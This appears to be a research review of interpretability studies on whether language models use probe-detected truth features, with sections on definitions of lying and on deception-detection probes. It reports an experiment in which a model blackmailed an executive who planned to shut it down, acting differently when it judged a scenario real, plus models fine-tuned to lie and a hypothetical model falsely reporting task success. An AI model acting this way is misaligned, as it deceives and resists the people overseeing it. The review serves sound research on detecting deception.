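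In the last layers, a probe on a single object's token could identify the total count more than 90% of the time, but swapping that token between images had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes on object tokens did much worse, yet inserting an object's token from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The object was the same and in the same place in both images, so the inserted token must have carried information from the rest of the two-object image.

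Probe accuracy did not match causal effect for the CLS token either. Probes could read the count from the token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping its value changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention was still writing new information into CLS in the middle layers, which would have overwritten the swapped value.

These results show that probe accuracy is a poor guide to where a model's computation happens. It is less clear whether the model uses the count in the late object tokens, because background tokens also carry the count by that stage, and swapping one token leaves many copies in place. The influential middle-layer tokens did not hold an accurate count either. In one test, inserting a token from the full three-object image into an image with one object raised the answer from 1 to 2, never to 3.

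### What would show that a feature is unread?

Grant and colleagues offer a definition that can make the question precise. For a later computation ψ and a set X of activations, they collect the changes that make no difference:

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

A feature is unread if this set contains every change in the feature that could occur, for every component that receives the activation and for all activations in the model's range of use. Testing only the final output as ψ is not enough, because one component might respond to the feature and another might cancel that response.

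The best evidence that a model does not use a feature is a proof from its weights, such as showing that the only outgoing matrix maps the feature's direction to zero. No experiment can be as conclusive, since nobody can run every input. An experiment can still provide strong evidence if researchers vary the feature over its natural range, on many kinds of task, and find no response in any later component. If they remove the feature instead, they should confirm that a newly trained probe can no longer find the information.

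Researchers also need evidence that their test would have detected an effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a check on directions that ought to matter. These were, for each concept, the direction to which the score of the concept's own word was most sensitive. The test detected all of these directions at layer 8 of a model with 160 million parameters, but only 7% of them at layer 8 of a model with 410 million. A null result at that layer of the larger model would therefore be almost no evidence that the model doesn't use a feature.

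According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a single null result supports only the verdict "not established", because it comes from one intervention at one place and strength, with one measure of the outcome. The feature might still matter on another task, or the model might be using a second copy of the same information.

### From a changed output to a belief

Positive results can also mislead. Suppose researchers add a supposed truth direction while a model reads "Paris is in Italy", and its answer to "Is this statement true?" changes from "No" to "Yes". The direction might represent truth, or it might only make "Yes" more likely. Asking "Is this statement false?" would distinguish these explanations, because adding the direction should now favour "No" only if it represents truth. *What Would Falsify It?* treats passing this general kind of specificity control as necessary but not sufficient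 for a causal claim.

Passing this test would show that the model uses the feature as a sign of truth when someone asks. A belief should also affect what the model infers and recommends, so researchers would want to check whether the same intervention changes its directions for driving from Rome to Paris.

A feature may have a wide range of effects without being a belief. If a prompt asks a model to imagine that Paris is in Italy and plan a holiday, a feature that marks what the model is imagining could affect its answers, its inferences and its travel advice. When the exercise ends and the user asks for help with a real trip, a supposition should stop affecting the advice, while a belief should continue to affect it.

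## Do models use the truth features that probes find?

Intervention experiments show that when a prompt asks a model whether a statement is true, the answer often depends on a feature that a truth probe can find. There is much less evidence that the same features affect a model's inferences, advice and plans, as a belief would.

### Moving statements along a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark collected statements simple enough for the models to understand. They computed a truth direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and called a probe that uses this direction a mass-mean probe. They then prompted models to label a statement true or false, moved the activations at the end of the statement along this direction, and measured how the probabilities of "true" and "false" changed. Moving a false statement's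 activations towards those of true statements made the model more likely to call it true. Since they moved the activations at a point before the model gave its answer, some later part of the model must have used the altered activations.

Directions from other kinds of probe also separated true statements from false ones on new datasets, but they affected the verdicts less. This may be because the difference between the averages includes numbers that vary a lot with the topic as well as with truth, while a probe trained to classify statements gives those numbers little weight, even if later layers use them.

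Li, Patel and colleagues tried something more ambitious in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which was to make the answers that models write in their own words more truthful. They used questions with labelled correct and incorrect answers to find attention heads whose outputs distinguished the two. As the model wrote a new answer, they shifted the output z of each of these heads at every step:

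z′ = z + ασθ

Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. With this shift, Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, answered 65.1% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, up from 32.5%.

So adding a truth direction can influence free text, but this doesn't show that the unaltered model relied on that direction. TruthfulQA also counts a refusal to comment as truthful, so part of the gain could come from more cautious answers.

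### From premises to conclusions

Suppose a model reads that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. It then reads that "June" is the correct answer to a question about when New York has its shortest days. If the model uses truth features in its reasoning, changing those features to represent the premises as false should also change how true they represent the conclusion to be.

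Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, first tested whether premises affect a probe's score on school science questions. In Llama-2-7B, a probe trained without premises gave the proposed answers an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone, 0.78 after premises that supported them and 0.24 after premises that contradicted them. However, replacing the premises with random characters typically moved the score by about as much as the real premises did, which makes it hard to interpret the score as a considered judgment. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved this error.

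They then intervened on Llama-2-13B by moving the activations at the end of each premise towards "false" in layers 8 to 14. The size of the shift was the distance between the average true and average false activations. The probe's probability fell for answers that the premises supported and rose for answers that the premises contradicted. The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points.

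The most informative part of the result is that the two kinds of answer moved in opposite directions. An attention head that only copied the truth feature from the premise to the conclusion would have lowered both. The model must have combined the feature with some information about how the premise bears on the conclusion, which is closer to what we expect of a belief than a changed verdict is.

The experiment has two limitations. It measured the conclusion with the same probe direction that the researchers used to move the premise, rather than by the model's later output. The feature may also represent what the text asserts rather than what the model accepts. Schouten and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of another model, OLMo-7B, tended more than the original to treat earlier statements as true, even when this contradicted its own evaluation of them.

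### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction may combine many smaller features, only some of which affect the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues looked for these smaller features in the general truth direction t_G, which Bürger's team had designed to work on negated statements too. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. In layer 20, at the last token of the prompt, t_G still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

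They split the activation h with a sparse autoencoder that had learned 16,384 features. If f_i is how strongly feature i is active and d_i is its direction, a probe with weights w has the score

w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i)

They ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used the size of w·d_i, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The other used the average size of the gradient of

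M = logit(True) − logit(False)

with respect to f_i, which measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the feature. The top 100 features on each list had 12 in common. Chance would produce fewer than one, but most of the features that the probe weights heavily were not among those that the output was most sensitive to. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

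Tiwari and colleagues then removed features by subtracting each f_i d_i from the activation and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. In every case the model still gave a valid "True" or "False". The flip rate for shared features peaked at 31% with 96 removed and fell to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

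The 6% figure shows that "probe-only" features can still affect the model's answers. These features fell below a cut-off in a ranking of sensitivity, but removing them still flipped about six times as many answers as removing random features did. On held-out statements, the rates were 8.5% and 1.0%. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any one input, so removing random ones changes the activation very little. Random changes of the same size would be a better control. Even so, the result gives no reason to think that the model ignores the probe-only features.

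The rankings themselves also turned out to be poor guides. A feature can line up well with the probe and hardly ever be active, in which case removing it does almost nothing. The researchers therefore chose another set by how much each feature actually contributed to the probe's score, taking its activity into account. They compared sets of 16 features over five repeated runs:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
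|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient for the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Features with the highest gradients did no better than those most closely aligned with the probe, probably because a gradient describes only tiny changes. Removing the whole direction t_G flipped 18.1% of answers. So this truth probe found something the model uses, although its weights alone were a bad guide to which features produced the effect.

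None of this made the model honest. The prompt had asked for wrong answers, and removing 16 shared features made the model slightly better at giving them. Accuracy on a set of 800 statements fell from 40% to 33%, which means that roughly 74 of the 90 changed answers went from correct to wrong. Of the 90, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but "True" answers were also more likely to change (about 12% did, compared with 4% of "False" answers).

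Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the shared features supply evidence in favour of answering "True". The concentration of flips on true statements is consistent with that conclusion. It would also be consistent with a feature that favours the word "True" regardless of the statement, if the model's preference for "True" had been weaker when that answer was correct.

The study covers one layer of one model, and other results suggest that such findings may not carry over. In the reward-trained Gemma model from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, adding the direction found by a perfectly accurate probe made almost no answers truthful. However, 18% may understate how much the answers depend on the information, because removing a single direction can leave copies of it behind. *Refit the Probe* reports that the decodable representations did matter to the models' performance when its experiments erased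 everything linear probes could find.

### Competing answers

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines how internal representations affect an answer that a model reaches after writing out its reasoning, rather than a one-token verdict of "True" or "False". The prompts set up a conflict, for example by claiming on the BBC's authority that the capital of France is New York and then asking what the capital is. The paper treats the representations of Paris and New York that arise during the reasoning as competing beliefs.

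To measure how strongly a candidate b is present, they copy an activation into a separate run of the model on the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the "x". If the model then writes about Paris, the activation scores 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. Averaging this score ψ over all L layers and all positions in the reasoning g gives the candidate's belief dominance:

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g|·L)) Σ_i Σ_ℓ ψ(h_i^ℓ, b)

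In practice, they used a band of middle and upper layers and only those positions where at least one candidate appeared.

With no misleading claim in the prompt, the correct answer led by a median of 0.45 in Gemma-3-27B. When the prompt asserted the wrong answer, the wrong answer led by 0.35. When the prompt only mentioned the wrong answer, as in "Ankara is a city" before a question about the capital of Afghanistan, the correct answer still led by 0.34. The wrong answer led by 0.40 when the prompt credited the claim to a reliable source and by 0.22 when it credited an unreliable one. Llama-3.3-70B was less affected, and the correct answer still led by 0.21 when the prompt plainly asserted the wrong one.

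The researchers also tested whether dominance affects the final choice. They added an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen at regular intervals during the reasoning, stopping before the final answer. The gap between the two answers' logits moved in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

That is evidence that these representations influence a decision over many steps. However, a success only required the gap to move, even if the answer stayed the same. It is also doubtful that the representations are beliefs in the sense that matters for lying. A representation of New York does not by itself represent the claim that New York is the capital of France, and strengthening it could make the model more likely to write "New York" whether or not the model represents that claim as true. To avoid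 relying on truth probes, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define beliefs by their role in guiding behaviour. Their experiment therefore tests how models use representations of candidate answers, and provides only indirect evidence about truth features.

### Implanted facts

Researchers can study the wider effects of belief by training a model to accept a falsehood. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues call the extent of these effects belief depth. They ask whether the model uses the falsehood in related reasoning, such as a rough numerical estimate several steps removed from it, and whether the model still holds to it when challenged or when examining its own answer. They also use linear probes to check whether the model represents the falsehood the same way as things it already knew.

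Training a model on many generated documents that took a fact for granted often implanted the fact deeply. The model then used it in related reasoning and held to it when challenged, much as it would with genuine knowledge. Putting the fact in a prompt or editing a small part of the network did not implant it deeply. Training on documents worked less well for facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. The model abandoned these more easily, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

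In these experiments, the probes' readings tended to agree with the model's behaviour. That is encouraging for lie detection, but it is a correlation. The same training could have changed the truth feature and the behaviour separately, and showing that one depends on the other would require changing the feature alone. The two also don't always agree. When Sturgeon's team trained a model thoroughly in a historical character's outlook, the model defended most of the character's errors, but the probe's scores moved only a little.

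### Features for report and flexible reasoning

The most extensive evidence that models use features widely is about concepts such as "spider" and "Spanish", not truth. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They took their hypothesis from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which says that information becomes consciously accessible when a limited-capacity hub makes it available to many brain processes. They looked for features with a similar function in Anthropic's Claude models, and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

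Their method starts from what a model might say. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a tiny change to the residual stream at position t would alter the final layer's stream at that position and every later one. They then averaged the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],  t′ ≥ t

Multiplying this matrix by the model's output matrix gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for "spider" to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at some point from then on. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space consists of all combinations of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

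To replace one concept with another, they measured how much of each direction an activation contained and exchanged the two amounts. If V has the two directions as its columns and c holds the two amounts, then

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

and the rest of the activation stays the same. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but replacing "spider" with "ant" in the middle layers changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unspoken step, such replacements produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

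The same swap also worked for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the right ones for China. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the intended answer, and 101 did at double strength. The failures were mostly cases where the lens had barely detected the original concept. When a swap works on several questions, several parts of the model evidently use the feature as a representation of the same content. The weights also support this, since in the middle layers the next MLP amplified J-lens directions roughly ten times as much as random ones.

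Directions outside the J-space might have the same effect. To check, the researchers built probes for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, then split each probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The inside part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it produced the intended answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they also held the concept's J-space values at their original levels, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of prompts, so most of its effect had passed through the J-space in later layers.

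Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read the next question. When asked to name the language, it answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

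The contrast was even sharper for line lengths. When the model continued a text with lines of a certain width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no number appeared in the J-lens and swapping numbers had no effect. When the model was asked how long a line was, it answered 46 and the number appeared in the lens. Swapping the number changed the answer to 65.

Finally, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. Performance also dropped sharply on translation, summaries and analogies, but barely changed on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

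### How much does the Anthropic paper establish?

Erik Hoel objects in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* that the main conclusion is built into the method. The lens finds directions that lead a model to say certain words, so we should expect those directions to affect what the model reports. Hoel considers a theory of consciousness that rests only on reportability scientifically trivial. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) takes the comparison with the brain more seriously. It describes close parallels with the human workspace, discusses the limits of those parallels and proposes further tests.

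Hoel's objection counts against treating the results on verbal report as a discovery about consciousness, but it has less force against the experiments on reasoning. The way the "spider" direction is constructed doesn't guarantee that swapping it for "ant" will change a count of legs. The researchers also tested whether the effect came from overlap between the "spider" and "8" directions. Swapping the unspoken concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer.

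Other models may show this less clearly. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and finds the evidence for some kind of internal working memory overwhelming. But the experiments on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimenter error or because the model was weaker. In the questions with an unspoken step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the concept. The reviewer suspects this was because the questions were too easy and used pairs with closely related directions, such as France and Paris.

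The lens also has directions only for single tokens, and it shows which concepts are present but not how they fit together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show that the model represents spiders as having eight legs, let alone that it takes this to be true. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and say they cannot make sense of some readouts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the lens, finds that averaging over every position adds noise from unimportant ones.

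### Information outside the J-space

The experiments on Spanish and line length show that information can lie outside the J-space, or have no effect through it, and still guide what a model does. So if the J-lens cannot detect a truth feature, the model might not use that feature, or it might use it for one narrow task. A feature used only for such a task would resemble Stich's subdoxastic states more than a belief.

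This complicates the distinction between "used" and "unused" features. Part of the model uses the line-length feature, so the feature meets the basic requirement of consumer theories, and its content seems clear. Yet the version the model uses to place line breaks isn't the one it reports. If a truth feature worked the same way, a probe might detect it and an intervention on it might affect some task, but the model could still be unable to use it to answer a question.

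Researchers could apply the same split to truth probes. They would divide the probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then change each part while the model answers questions, draws conclusions and gives advice. If only the part inside affected these tasks, a probe that relied mostly on the remainder would be a poor guide to what the model believes, even if it was accurate. However, a model may not represent its acceptance of a statement with the word "true". It might have no single word for this, and the lens could then miss a feature that many parts of the model use.

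### Beyond true-or-false questions

In most experiments that intervene directly on truth features, researchers ask the model to judge whether a statement is true. The question can prompt the model to evaluate the statement's truth, and Poulis's team found that it can also change the truth direction. So even if a model uses a truth feature when asked for a verdict, it may not use the one that is present when nobody asks.

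There is some reason to expect models to use these features. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, then more slowly came to separate true statements from false ones along a linear direction, which improved its predictions of later tokens. Experiments on pretrained language models fitted the same pattern. A truth feature that develops this way helps a model predict how reliable the rest of a text will be, but it need not affect what the model recommends to someone who asks for help.

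Results can also differ when a model answers open questions rather than judges statements true or false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared a general truth direction with directions specific to particular kinds of truthfulness. It pushed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model away from the truth along each direction while the model answered 1,024 factual questions. Most of the specific directions affected the answers, and the one for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) harmed them more than the general direction did. The paper suggests that a general direction may be enough for monitoring a model, but that reliably changing its behaviour seems to require specific ones. If so, the probe that best classifies statements across many topics might not detect the feature that most affects a given answer.

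Yes-or-no answers can lead experimenters to underestimate a model's use of a feature as well as overestimate it. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, a linear probe could identify which of two events a question presented as the cause, but the model's yes-or-no answers did not reflect the difference. An experimenter who looked only at those answers might conclude that the model does not use this information, even though it could still affect a longer explanation.

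In tests involving longer pieces of work, a model may suspect that the situation is staged, as happened in one of Anthropic's experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant with access to company email. It learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that the same executive was having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. The model seems to have been using a representation of the situation as unreal to decide what to do, which is much closer to using a belief than answering "False" is.

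But the reviewer points out that removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write the words, and what a model has already written affects what it does next. The blackmail might therefore have resulted from the missing sentences rather than a missing belief. A cleaner experiment would change a truth feature only while the model reads a fact, such as that a ferry does not run on Sundays, and not while it writes an itinerary. If the itinerary then included a Sunday crossing, the feature would have affected a plan without anyone asking the model whether the statement was true.

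## When a probe contradicts the answer, is the model lying?

A Llama model playing a Ptolemaic astronomer denied that the Earth travels around the Sun, although a probe typically classed such statements as true. Whether the denial was a lie depends on what the probe detects and what counts as a lie.

### Lying, deceiving and being wrong

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is telling someone something you believe to be false, with the intention that they believe it. Someone who says something false but sincerely believes it is therefore mistaken rather than lying, and a lie can turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes his comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens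 to be there. The prisoner has lied, although he hasn't deceived anyone about where his comrade is.

Traditionally defined, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that you believe to be false. A true statement can do this. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her reply is true, but she had a date with Valentino last night, so she is trying to deceive John without lying to him.

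A system such as a broken thermometer can be wrong without having any beliefs. The traditional definition of deceiving refers to the deceiver's beliefs, but some alternatives do not. Lying is harder to separate from belief. Some writers define lying as any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information, but this definition erases the difference between lying and deceiving.

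The philosopher Roy Sorensen defines lying as asserting what one does not believe, so a liar need not believe the opposite. This definition presumably applies only to speakers who have beliefs. Otherwise, a system with no beliefs would be lying whenever it asserted anything, even that Paris is in France.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a lie requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated but tells a dean that he didn't. The student doesn't expect the dean to believe him, but he knows the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson thinks this is a lie. Lie-detection researchers often don't require an intention to deceive either, and Cooney and colleagues count as a lie any false statement that the speaker believes to be false.

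An actor who says on stage that he is dying doesn't intend the audience to believe it, so on the traditional definition he isn't lying. Nor is he lying on Carson's definition, which requires a liar to vouch for the truth of what he says. In the astronomer example, if the user asked for a performance, the model's denial may be no more of a lie than the actor's line, even if the model believes that the Earth moves.

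### Deception without belief

Biologists need a definition of deception that works for animals with no complex beliefs or intentions. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that approach. Brian Skyrms measures the information that a signal m carries about a state of the world q as

I(m, q) = log₂(P(q|m) / P(q))

Suppose the chance that a mate is at a certain spot is 10% before a flash and 80% after it. The flash then carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information in favour of a mate. If a *Photuris* female made the flash, there is no mate, so the flash carries misinformation. On Skyrms's account, the flash is deceptive if signals of this type also systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver.

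Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, object that deception need not benefit the deceiver or harm the target, since people sometimes tell white lies that help the listener but hurt the speaker. They propose that a state is deceptive if its function is to misinform someone or keep them from learning something, and it succeeds. They use "function" in much the same sense as consumer theories do, which lets them distinguish deception from error. Tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys from food. A monkey that gives the same call because it mistakenly thinks it has seen a predator also misinforms the others, but that is not the call's function. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) extends the idea to people, whose behaviour can have the function of misleading others even when they don't intend it to.

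The philosopher Leonard Dung proposed another definition for AI, under which a system deceives if its behaviour causes or sustains false beliefs and it behaves that way because those beliefs serve its goals.

On a functional definition of deception, a language model could deceive people without believing anything. Suppose developers reward a model when human raters think it has finished a task, and the model starts reporting success on unfinished tasks. If training strengthened these reports because they misled the raters, the reports have the function of misleading people. But if training rewarded only a confident tone, and some confident reports happen to be false, the raters' false beliefs are a side effect. Researchers would have to study what the training rewarded to tell which happened, because a truth probe can't distinguish the two cases.

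### When answers and probes disagree

In an early study of such disagreements, *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J with linear probes on the models' last layer, taking into account how confident the answers and probes were. Suppose the right answer is "No" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 95%. If the probe gives "No" 97%, they call the case "deception", a term from earlier work, but say they don't mean that the model intends to deceive. If the probe gives "No" only 55%, they call it confabulation. The probe counts as correct in both cases, but in the second it is hardly any evidence that the model knew the answer. Their third category, heterogeneity, covers disagreements that arise because probes are more accurate on some questions and the models' answers are more accurate on others.

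The probes were more accurate than the answers on all three sets of questions, but by only 0.7 to 4.5 percentage points on two of them, general knowledge and school science. Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the model was unsure. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of "deception" cases only in the third set, which consisted of true and false claims, and the probes also made many errors there. The models' answers to this set were right 50% to 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. The prompt may have failed to make the models judge the claims. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt format per experiment and think better formats would probably change the results, especially on this set.

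They also combined the two sources, giving each answer the probability

p = λ·p_probe + (1 − λ)·p_answer

with λ chosen on separate questions. For GPT-J on the science questions, the answers alone were 84.1% accurate, the probe was 88.6% accurate and the combination was 90.5% accurate. The answers therefore contained correct information that the probe missed. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe shows what the model really thinks and the answer conceals it.

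The probes also did better partly because they were trained on labelled examples for this task, while the models were not. After GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on correct answers, its answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on science and 4.0 on the true-or-false claims, but trailed it by 1.7 on general knowledge. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the proportions may have changed. But researchers still have to rule out the possibility that a model is answering confidently without knowing the answer.

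### Four explanations for the astronomer's "No"

If the astronomer's denial was a confabulation, the model had no settled view about the Earth's motion and produced an answer that sounded right. Researchers can test this by asking the question many times in neutral conversations, with varied wording. A confabulating model's answers should vary, and a well-calibrated probe should give an intermediate probability. Confabulation is implausible for the astronomer because Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered consistently as an ordinary assistant. It would be the first explanation to suspect if the question were about the date of an obscure medieval treaty.

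The probe might instead track something other than the model's view, such as what most people accept or what the instructions call for. Researchers can check this with cases where these properties differ from the truth, as in the tests with negated statements, popular misconceptions and sums in the wrong brackets. If the probe tracks one of these other properties, its disagreement with the answer is not evidence of a lie.

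The probe may also track truth through a feature that no part of the model uses. Researchers could support this explanation only by intervening on the feature across many kinds of input. The disagreement would then be between the model's answer and the researchers' classifier. The model could still be lying, but the evidence would have to come from another feature or from its behaviour.

For the denial to be a lie, the model must at least believe that the Earth moves. A useful experiment is to change the truth feature and repeat the question. If a model is trying to give wrong answers and uses the feature to work out which answer is wrong, moving the feature from "true" to "false" should change its answer from "No" to "Yes". A model that says "No" because astronomers of the period would have said so should still say "No".

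The experiment is less informative when a model has a reason to deny one particular fact. A thief who denies taking the money would say the same thing if he came to believe he was innocent. It may help to vary what the listener knows. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. If a model repeats a denial to a user who has already proved the denial false, this looks more like a habit than an attempt to mislead, though human liars sometimes also persist after being caught.

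### Probes trained on deceptive behaviour

Some probes are trained on examples of honest and deceptive behaviour rather than on true and false statements, which avoids having to compare a truth feature with an answer. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one from pairs of activations, one produced under an instruction to be honest and the other under an instruction to be deceptive. In the version Cooney's team rebuilt, the instructions accompany short factual statements. The probe scores each token in a new reply and averages the scores. Researchers set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary, harmless replies.

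Any feature that reliably accompanies deception can be used to detect it. The feature might represent the instruction to deceive, a plan to mislead someone or the role of a villain. Smith and colleagues note that it could even be a side product of deception, so a feature that the rest of the model never uses would work as well as any other while the correlation lasted. They compare this to interrogation, which works partly because liars tend to be more stressed than honest people. An interrogator who notices stress has not learned what the suspect believes, and some people lie without feeling stressed.

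A successful deception probe therefore doesn't show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, or identify which part of a reply the model supposedly believes to be false. A truth probe does give a reading for a particular statement, but it wouldn't be expected to flag deception that uses only true statements.

Berger (2026) tested this weakness on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. He wrote an honest reply, a false reply and a true but misleading reply to each of 97 questions. For example, the misleading reply to a question about what a hippopotamus eats was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope. He trained one set of truth probes on statements alone and another on statements that answered a question in a short dialogue. The table shows the share of each kind of reply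 that the probes classified as false.

| Model and probe training | False replies | Misleading truths | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, statements alone | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama, dialogues | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma, statements alone | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma, dialogues | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral, statements alone | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral, dialogues | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

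The probes trained on statements alone missed about half of the misleading truths, and Berger concludes that lie detectors have a serious blind spot. But a perfect truth probe would have missed them all, since the replies were true. The probes must have responded partly to something other than truth, and training on dialogues strengthened this response. They may have learned to detect replies that differ from what the question leads us to expect, as both false answers and evasions do.

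Berger ran these replies through each model as finished text and recorded its activations. The models didn't write or choose the replies in order to deceive anyone, so the table shows how the probes classify misleading text, not whether they would detect a model that was trying to deceive. In a separate experiment, he told the models to deceive without lying and let them choose among the three replies. With two worked examples in the prompt, Gemma chose the misleading truth for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama for 67, but Mistral for only 22.

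### Error rates on prompted and trained lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of harmless ones. When Cooney's team repeated the work, they found the released code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the averages for whole replies. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in a role-playing test.

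Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of tests that includes lies prompted by instructions and lies learned through fine-tuning. They tested the deception probe and an older method that uses patterns in the probabilities of a model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie. In many settings, both had a balanced accuracy near chance. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it passes, so a detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5.

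Cooney's team then ran a larger comparison across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. For prompted lies, they used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. All four of their detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

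To study trained lies, they fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One version learned to assume that the user is a woman. It used feminine endings when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but said no when the user asked whether it knew their gender. In its written reasoning, it stated what it "knew" about the user's gender and that it should deny knowing it. On new questions where the user's gender was relevant, versions of this kind acted on the assumption 60% of the time with one Qwen model and 78% with the other. This is some evidence that they had learned more than a set of responses.

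| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

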